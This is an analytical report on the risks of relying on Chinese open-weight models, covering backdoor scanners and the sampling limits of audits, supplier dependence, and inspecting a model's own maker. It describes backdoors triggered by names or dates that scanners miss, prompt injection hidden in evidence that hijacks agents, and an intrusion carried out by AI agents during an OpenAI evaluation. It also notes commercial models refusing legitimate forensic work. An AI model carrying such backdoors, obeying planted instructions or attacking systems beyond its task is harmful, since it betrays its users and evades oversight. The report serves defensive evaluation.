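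No scanner can detect that a summary has left out an important shipment. Suppose Qwen extracts details from 10,000 customs records, and a reporter checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. The reporter can be 95% confident that the model made mistakes in no more than about 1% of the records, or 100. But if a backdoor hides one company that appears in only three records, the sample has about a 9% chance of including any of them. The reporter would do better to search the original records for the companies that matter to the story, extract the same details with a model from another country, and check where the two models disagree.

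These precautions make Kimi a reasonable choice for reviewing routine code at a food delivery company, where people can correct most mistakes. They are not enough for a military system that has to act on the model's output within seconds, because nobody would have time to check it.

### What would change the verdict

A scanner would deserve more trust if independent teams planted the test backdoors without telling its builders what they were. Two of the 41 models in Microsoft's main test came from another developer, and the scanner caught both, but they used the same trigger as the rest. A better test would include triggers based on topic or writing style, backdoors trained to ignore text that only resembles their trigger, and several kinds of harm. The models would need to be close in size to the leading Chinese releases, and the testers should plant some backdoors early in training, as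 a model's maker could, rather than through later fine-tuning.

Testing the scanner would take a few hundred models. If it found all of 59 independently planted backdoors, its users could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of backdoors like those. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models, it would have to scan about 300 of them without a false alarm. Training that many models at a realistic size would be expensive. Attackers would also study any scanner that became standard, so the teams would need to keep planting new backdoors designed to evade it.

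Published training data would also help, but Moonshot or Alibaba could leave out any poisoned examples. To check that the data produced the released weights, outsiders would need the training code, the order in which the model saw the data, and enough computing power to repeat at least part of the training. If outsiders could choose several stretches of the training after the maker had committed to its records, and then reproduce them, a maker hiding a few hundred poisoned documents would be much more likely to be caught.

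## Dependence on the rival's next release, licences and tools

A Chinese model with no slant and no backdoor could still leave its users dependent on China. A ministry that builds its document system around Kimi will probably want the next version too, and Moonshot and the Chinese government will decide whether to release it to them. Sharma thinks this dependence matters more than sabotage. She points out that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor, and argues that Huawei's power came from its customers having to return to it for supplies.

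How much power a supplier has depends on which parts of the system it controls and how hard they are to replace.

| What the user relies on | Who controls it | What China could withdraw | How fast the user could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The downloaded copy | The user | Nothing | No need to move until the copy is out of date |
| The next version | The maker and the Chinese government | The release itself | As soon as another supplier's model is good enough |
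| The licence | The maker | Free use of later versions by some businesses | Existing copies can stay in use; a host may need a deal or another model |
| Serving software and file formats | Mostly American companies and open communities | Very little | Usually no need to move |
| Chips | Nvidia or Huawei, depending on what the user bought | Huawei's chips and support | Days to adapt a model, much longer to replace the chips |
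| Derivatives and skills | Whoever built or learned them | Nothing that already exists | Almost at once for simple uses, months for an embedded model |

### What three American companies told Congress

The most detailed evidence on switching comes from the House committees' investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

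IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had never paid one. Alibaba therefore has no contract or account with Airbnb that it could cancel.

DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. All 25 families could meet the $5,000 threshold with total spending of only $125,000, so the count shows variety more than heavy reliance. DoorDash gave its estimates of switching times to investigators who disapproved of Chinese models, so it had a reason to make switching sound easy.

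Companies do change models, however. DoorDash's research lab posted that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had relied on before, according to Quartz (2026). Lindy, another American company, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June, according to the Yicai Global opinion article *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*.

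Both companies moved towards cheaper models, and moving back could be expensive even if the engineering were easy. For some users, price may be a bigger obstacle to leaving Chinese models than any technical difficulty. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. The committees did not compare costs for companies that run models on their own hardware, where the difference could be much smaller.

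Anysphere, which makes Cursor, is more deeply committed to a Chinese model than a company that only sends it questions. It built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, by training Kimi K2.5 further on code. This training changed Kimi's weights, so Anysphere can't transfer it directly to a different model. It could reuse its training examples and tests, but it would have to repeat the training.

The committees say Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin stresses that the company has made no decision and set no timetable. Cursor also has an unusual alternative in the Grok models, which SpaceX, its owner since August, is developing with Cursor's help, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. If Cursor does stop using Kimi, that won't show that a company not owned by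 a model developer could do the same.

### Whether the next release will come

Reuters' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* gave the clearest sign that the supply of Chinese models could stop. It reported in July 2026 that Commerce Ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Two of its unnamed sources said the discussions covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect.

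A discussion among Chinese legal experts in May may show what the limits would look like, according to Reuters. The experts proposed that developers only have to register basic open-source tools, that more advanced technology go through a security review, and that the most sensitive frontier models stay in China or remain unpublished. Under such a system, a hospital could probably still download a small model to summarise patient records, but a defence ministry that needed to match China's best model could not get that model.

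According to the Reuters account, officials were concerned with protecting Chinese technology, and two sources described deep worry that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to hack Chinese systems. Nothing in the account suggests that officials wanted to coerce foreign users, but a foreign ministry would lose access to the next release whatever the motive.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have judged their risks acceptable. He expects it to step in only if security risks that it can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects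 openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. If so, Beijing is most likely to stop the releases that would be most useful as a counterweight.

A maker can also close a model for business reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thinks the most likely explanation is that it wanted to sell cloud services. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) noted in April that releasing a model brings prestige but doesn't pay for training and running it. Alibaba published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8, but a user who had planned on every top Qwen model being open would have missed a generation.

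Smaller Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to keep publishing open models. Webster says open releases help them attract investors and staff, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve every customer while training the next model. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add the motive of undermining the revenue of American competitors that sell closed models.

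These incentives make a sudden end to all Chinese open releases unlikely, but they don't guarantee that the best model will stay free. The chairmen write in the House Homeland Security Committee's report that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If so, the supply of open models depends partly on how long the state will pay.

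### What a cut-off would cost

If the releases stopped, a ministry's copy of Kimi would gradually fall behind newer models. A copy that started six months behind the best closed models would be about 18 months behind after a year, probably too far to serve as a counterweight.

If Beijing withheld a release, the ministry could keep its old copy or switch to a better model published by someone else. It would lose at most the difference between the withheld model and the best one it could get elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the top American open model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. That was before Amazon released Ergo. If Ergo or a successor caught up, the ministry would lose little by going without the next Kimi.

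Customers of hosted models can lose far more, and much faster. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Reuters. The administration has since lifted the controls on Fable, but only some trusted American organisations can use Mythos. No order from Beijing could disable copies of Kimi on other people's machines, so a downloaded Chinese model is a good fallback even if its maker never publishes another.

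### New terms for large hosts

Makers can also publish the next model but charge some companies to use it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, according to Sharma. Webster reports that Alibaba then sought a share of revenue from outside companies that run its Qwen 3.8 model for customers.

These terms are aimed at hosts, so they probably wouldn't affect a hospital running a small Qwen model on its own machines. But most K3 users have to rent hardware, and many will depend on a host's agreement with Moonshot. Beijing could press Moonshot to refuse an agreement to any host that serves a foreign defence ministry. The host would then have to drop K3 or break the licence. Moonshot couldn't switch off the host's copy, but it could sue, and a large cloud company probably wouldn't risk a lawsuit for one customer.

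So far the terms look more like an attempt to make money than to exert political pressure. Meta's licence for Llama also restricts some commercial users, as Sharma acknowledges, and Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3. New terms don't stop anyone from using the versions they already have, so a host that dislikes the K3 licence can keep offering an earlier Kimi while it looks for a replacement.

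### Who controls the software

To run a model, a computer needs a program that loads the weights, accepts users' requests and schedules the calculations. Most of the common software for this isn't under Chinese control. Hugging Face created safetensors, the file format that DeepSeek uses. GGUF, a format popular for compressed models on small computers, comes from llama.cpp, a project started by the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov. The serving program vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of this software is built on PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta and now belongs to an independent foundation.

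Many programs for running models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a developer can often replace Qwen with Mistral by changing a web address and a model name. The new model may still respond differently to the same instructions, so the developer has to repeat the tests and rewrite some prompts. This testing is much of the work of switching, and an organisation without proper tests has to write them first.

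Chinese organisations are building their own versions of this infrastructure. Alibaba and a Chinese open-source committee started ModelScope, a site for sharing models, in November 2022, according to the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes work at two Chinese institutes, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, on development tools, data platforms and evaluation systems, including FlagOpen, OpenDataLab and OpenCompass. A foreign ministry that chose among Chinese models by their OpenCompass scores would be relying on China both to supply the models and to evaluate them.

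Open-source tools are hard to withdraw. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that American export controls can't currently target machine-learning frameworks because they are open source. China would also struggle to withdraw a published tool from foreign users, though Chinese developers could stop improving it.

### The move towards Chinese chips

Chips could create a stronger dependence. A model's weights are only numbers, but how fast a chip processes them depends on the numbers' format and on kernels, small programs that run the calculations on a particular kind of chip. If a chip can't handle a format directly, software has to convert the numbers, which can slow the model down or use more memory. Nvidia's lead comes partly from CUDA, its software for programming its chips, which developers have built on for years.

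In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was for "the next generation of domestically produced chips". According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in the spring of 2026. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes growing adoption of Chinese hardware. Sharma thinks the aim is for popular models to create demand for Chinese chips.

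That hasn't locked in foreign users so far. Sharma says that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days, not years, and a model that runs on both Huawei and Nvidia chips gives its user more choice. But if Chinese developers stopped supporting Nvidia's chips or designed models that ran much worse on them, users with Nvidia hardware would have to pay more to run each new release, write their own kernels or change models.

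A government that buys the chips and the model together is more exposed. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, and Sharma also treats the retraction as evidence of Washington's power over Malaysia. Choosing Nvidia instead would have left Malaysia dependent on American export rules, which can change within months. Washington imposed a cap on developing countries' computing power one January and withdrew it by May. Few governments can avoid depending on the United States or China for chips, whichever model they run.

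### What people build around a model

The number of derivatives roughly indicates how much work depends on one model family. Luong put Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face at more than 100,000 in March 2026, and the count had passed 150,000 by the summer. These totals include abandoned experiments, compressed copies and products with many users. Derivatives may inherit hidden behaviour from the original model, and Alibaba can't recall them.

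One expensive model built on a rival's may be better evidence of dependence than thousands of experiments. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent $40 million on a model built on Qwen, according to Yicai Global. Any documents, expert corrections and tests it paid for could help it train a different base model. But it would lose the computing time it spent on Qwen's weights, and some of what its engineers know about Qwen's behavior would no longer be useful. The cost of leaving Qwen therefore depends on how the $40 million was divided between these things, which can't be worked out from the total.

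Some customers don't know they depend on a Chinese model. The committees say Composer 2's origin became public only after an independent developer identified it, although Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5. Constantin describes a backlash in India against Sarvam, a laboratory backed to build a sovereign Indian model, for reselling DeepSeek. A ministry that bought from Sarvam to avoid foreign suppliers could still end up with a Chinese model.

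The House chairmen think Beijing intends to create such ties. They write that China's State Council has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described an approach of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The second phrase is much more revealing, since almost any government hopes its technology will have international influence. But the chairmen's foreword names neither the researchers nor the academy, and without the original document a reader can't tell whether the researchers were describing government policy or recommending one.

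Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who works on AI for robots, makes a similar case under his own name in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit*. He proposes that China gain influence by spreading open-source AI and the technical standards that go with it, as the United States did with TCP/IP, the rules by which computers communicate over the internet. His proposal shows that the strategy has a serious advocate in China, but not that Alibaba or Moonshot publishes models to carry it out. Wide adoption could also give Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026).

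Building on a rival's model need not lead to permanent dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's Llama. They later became the leading suppliers of open models. But they had the money, engineers and chips to train their own models, which most ministries lack.

### Testing the Huawei comparison

Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and Sharma says the work is still unfinished after six years. DoorDash's worst-case estimate for replacing a Chinese model is six months. Even if that is far too optimistic, replacing a model is much easier than replacing a phone network, because it requires no work on masts and no new radios.

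The comparison fits better when a government buys a whole system from China. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national phone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. A country that relied on Chinese suppliers for its chips, cloud service, engineer training and AI model could be in a similar position, even though it could freely copy the model's weights.

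Sharma thinks the Huawei comparison applies to the chips, services and skills training around the models, but not to the weights themselves, and she calls today's dependence "shallow". She would worry if adopters built up fine-tuned models, tools and trained staff faster than they could move them to another supplier. Huawei has promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, although American companies run similar programmes. Southeast Asia's main regional models have so far used both American and Chinese base models, which makes it easier for their developers to change suppliers.

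The evidence on switching comes from three American technology companies with skilled engineers. A regional hospital that bought a finished system from a contractor might take much longer to switch than DoorDash, particularly if the contractor had gone out of business. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for hospitals or ministries.

Switching drills could measure this dependence. A varied group of organisations, including at least one that has fine-tuned its model heavily and one that runs it on Huawei chips, could each replace a working Chinese model with the best open model from elsewhere. They would record the staff time, the change in running costs and any loss of accuracy on their own tasks. If most finished within weeks at a similar cost, the chairmen's comparison with Huawei would not hold for the models themselves. If the same drill took longer every year, Sharma's warning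 about growing dependence would be coming true.

Researchers would also need to know which organisations use Chinese models. According to Reuters, the Trump administration is considering making American companies publicly disclose their use of these models, mainly to discourage them from relying on them. Such a rule would help researchers choose whom to test, but it wouldn't cover the foreign governments most likely to buy the chips, cloud service and model together.

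## Whether such a model can be used against its own maker

When a government uses a Chinese model against a Chinese target, the target has the same weights, may have stronger unpublished models, and probably knows much more about how the model was trained. These advantages seriously weaken some kinds of check and barely affect others.

### When both sides have the same weights

Others can use a published model to counter its own maker in anything the model can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Chinese hackers could use the model this way, but Firefox's maintainers can also run it to see which fixes are most urgent.

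Having the same model file doesn't make the two sides equal. A state with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies. It can also rehearse attacks in private on an exact copy of the model that a foreign ministry uses. An attacker could do the same with Amazon's Ergo, but Kimi's maker, Moonshot, also has Kimi's training data and unpublished test results.

### How far open models trail

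In 2026, two groups measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that in general ability they had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its composite index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and just under seven months behind in a long simulated attack on a company network. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

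The House committees write that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity, citing the report that Zhipu's newest model rivals Mythos Preview. If that report is right, the lag is about five months, only a month or two shorter than Epoch's estimate.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

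These figures all measure distance from the American frontier, because the best closed models are American. A country with dependable access to those models already has a stronger counterweight to China than any Chinese model it could download. Chinese open models matter more to countries that lack such access or fear losing it. The gap that matters to them is between the best model they can download and the best one Beijing can use, and nobody outside China has measured it.

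Chinese makers sell some models only through an API, but in Epoch's data these appear no better than the ones they publish. Alibaba's API-only Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, against 151.6 for Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day in April 2026. The closed Qwen3-Max of September 2025 scored 144.9, slightly less than an open Qwen3 model from that July. The margins of error are several points wide, so both pairs are effectively tied.

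Epoch can't score a model that its maker hasn't shown to anyone. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that Z.ai had a model that outsiders couldn't run on their own machines and that Chinese law would have let the intelligence services ask for. Every maker has a period like this between finishing a model and publishing it. Outsiders don't know how long it usually lasts in China, or whether state agencies use it.

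### The Chinese military wants the same models

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are seeking systems built on the same model families. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information and analyse flight paths. Another request was for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect it to a training ground for cyber operations.

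In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia chips to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained on outputs from its R1 model. If so, the laboratory planned to rely on a model built from an American company's weights.

These documents don't show how widely the military uses the models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek-based tools in the six months to October 2025, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times that month counted a dozen PLA tenders that pointed to DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. A tender also describes what a unit wants to buy, so it can't show whether the system worked. According to the Jamestown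 Foundation, some Chinese military researchers found that DeepSeek's V3 could assign targets too aggressively, and others worried that adversaries could manipulate a model whose workings are partly public.

The tenders mean that a copy of DeepSeek gives a foreign defence ministry no advantage over a Chinese unit that has the same file, although the ministry is still better off than if only the Chinese unit had it. The tenders offer little reassurance about backdoors, because a trigger such as a foreign contractor's project name would never appear in a Chinese unit's work, and the maker could always give its own military a clean copy.

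### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence that a Chinese model can work as an inspector comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into part of the company's production systems that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

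Hugging Face noticed the intrusion partly through AI. A language model sorts its security alerts to separate real signals from everyday noise, and a combination of those signals exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyze the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

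Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The analysis required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

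GLM-5.2 did not identify the attacker. In its disclosure, the company said it did not know which model was behind the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a statement that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its own models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

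*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an American model attacking an American company and a Chinese model helping the defence. The case shows that an open model can help investigate an American laboratory's conduct when closed American models refuse, though those refusals mattered more than the models' nationality. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed about a week before the disclosure, found that the Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. CAISI treated this as a gap in the model's safeguards, but an investigator may need a model that will work with such material. An American open-weight model might also have done the job, although CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available when it was released.

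The investigation is much weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Chinese suspect. Z.ai had no obvious interest in protecting OpenAI, and GLM-5.2 was working on the log before anyone had named its author. Hugging Face also doesn't say how many important events the model missed.

If the intruder had been a Chinese military unit, GLM-5.2 might have done equally well, because a server log is mostly commands, times and account names, with little to trigger a political slant. That slant is more likely to affect a report that weighs who was responsible, or a search through Chinese-language documents. A Chinese military suspect is plausible, since the House Homeland Security Committee's report with the Select Committee has an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", and Zhipu is Z.ai's former name.

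### Changing only the suspect

Researchers could test this missing case directly by planting a known list of findings in realistic evidence from break-ins, procurement fraud and influence campaigns. Each model would see three versions of the evidence, identical except that one names a Chinese suspect, one names an American suspect and one names nobody. The main score would be the share of planted findings the model missed. Researchers should also count false accusations, because a model could reduce its misses by accusing everyone.

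The researchers would have to change the names everywhere, including in email addresses and file paths, or the model might infer the real suspect. They should run the test in Chinese as well as English, because CAISI found much more slant in Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese answers than in its English ones. They should also include American and European models, since comparing the models would help explain any difference.

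| Pattern in missed findings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only Chinese models miss more when the suspect is Chinese | Something in the Chinese makers' training |
| All models miss more when the suspect is Chinese | Shared training text |
| All models miss more whenever the evidence names a suspect | Names distract the models, whatever the country |
| Chinese models miss no more under any name | No sign of protection on this kind of evidence |

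Suppose a model normally misses 10% of findings. If each version of the evidence counts as a separate sample, researchers would need about 700 planted findings per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses security evidence and varies the suspect. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen varied the customer for whom a model wrote code. The nearest experiment is *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which had four models rate how far they agreed with statements on various subjects. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China" than when it attributed it to "a person". DeepSeek Reasoner had the strongest bias, agreeing 6.18% less than when the prompt named no source.

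That is evidence against the simplest fear, that a Chinese model will favour anyone Chinese. But agreeing with an opinion is a different task from finding a hidden payment in a set of accounts, and a model could be harsh towards private Chinese people and still protect the Chinese state.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A model used as an inspector also has to read material that its target wrote. A company under investigation could hide a sentence in an invoice that tells any AI system to skip the next ten pages. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can work even on a model with no backdoor or slant.

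In September 2025, CAISI tested how easily such attacks could hijack AI agents. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. A newspaper that let such an agent read files from a Chinese ministry would take a serious risk.

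Later results suggest that Chinese models need not have this weakness. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

The tailored attacks are the better guide to what a maker under investigation might do. Z.ai could spend months searching for attacks that work on its own copy of GLM without the investigator knowing. Any other target of an investigation could do the same, because the weights are public. Someone attacking a closed model has to send each attempt to the company that runs it, which may notice.

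Disconnecting the inspecting model from the internet would stop it from sending out credentials, but it could still obey an instruction to leave something out. An investigator can guard against this by using ordinary software to check that the model processed every file, and by adding a few known findings to the evidence. If the model fails to report those, the investigator needs to check its other results by hand.

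### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A newspaper that doesn't fully trust one model can have another review the same material. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, both miss a given problem 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spot, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

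*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, both reviewers miss 5.5%.

An average can hide the overlap that matters most. Suppose a file contains 1,000 problems, 20 of which involve Xinjiang. Both reviewers miss all 20, and each also misses 80 of the other 980 at random. About 27 problems, or 2.7%, would then get past both reviewers. That looks like a good result, but it includes every problem involving Xinjiang, so a newspaper investigating forced labour there would get nothing it could use from the review.

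Whether a derivative of a Chinese model counts as a second supplier depends on what the user needs it for. If a Singaporean company maintains its own version of Qwen, that version can stay available after Alibaba goes bankrupt or withdraws its service. It is less useful as a second inspector, because it starts with the same weights as Qwen and probably misses many of the same problems. Using several Qwen derivatives therefore may not provide independent checks.

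Further training can make a derivative differ from its parent, as Perplexity's retrained R1 did on censored subjects, but a new name or owner doesn't prove that it does. Models from separate companies may also behave alike. Kimi and Qwen have different weights, but their makers answer to the same government. If the disputed claim that Moonshot distilled K3 from an Anthropic model is true, K3 and Claude may also share some errors.

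A user can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by giving both the same 500 problems with known answers. If each model misses 50, they would share about 5 misses if their errors were independent, and all 50 if they failed on exactly the same problems. The newspaper should run this test separately on problems that involve China. A Qwen derivative that shares only as many misses as chance would predict would be a useful second reviewer, despite its origin. Until someone has run that test, a model from another country with different base weights is the better choice.

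### Why the fallback survives best

A fallback model only has to keep working when a service disappears, so it doesn't need to match the rival or judge it fairly. Suppose a hospital uses DeepSeek's online service to draft discharge letters, and Beijing cuts it off during a dispute. A copy of the same model on the hospital's own machines would keep producing letters, and the hospital could reuse most of its instructions and tests. Beijing would then have much less leverage from threatening to end the service.

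Most of the problems with the other uses hardly arise when a hospital uses the model to write discharge letters. The hospital has no rival in this task, so it doesn't matter that the Chinese military has the same weights or that DeepSeek may have a better model in its laboratory. A slant on Taiwan seldom affects these letters. AISI warns at length about the misuse of open models but also describes them as "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate".

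The hardware doesn't have to be expensive either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The copy will become outdated if Beijing stops later releases, but discharge letters don't get much harder from year to year.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for the inspection after the services it tried first would not do the work. It had to find this replacement during an attack, and it now advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines beforehand.

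A backdoor remains a danger, particularly one triggered by a date or a piece of news, because it could make the fallback fail in the crisis it was meant for. Besides isolating the machine and having staff check the letters, the hospital can run its tests with the system date set months ahead. It can also keep a Mistral or Gemma model on the same machine, which requires little more than disk space and some testing.
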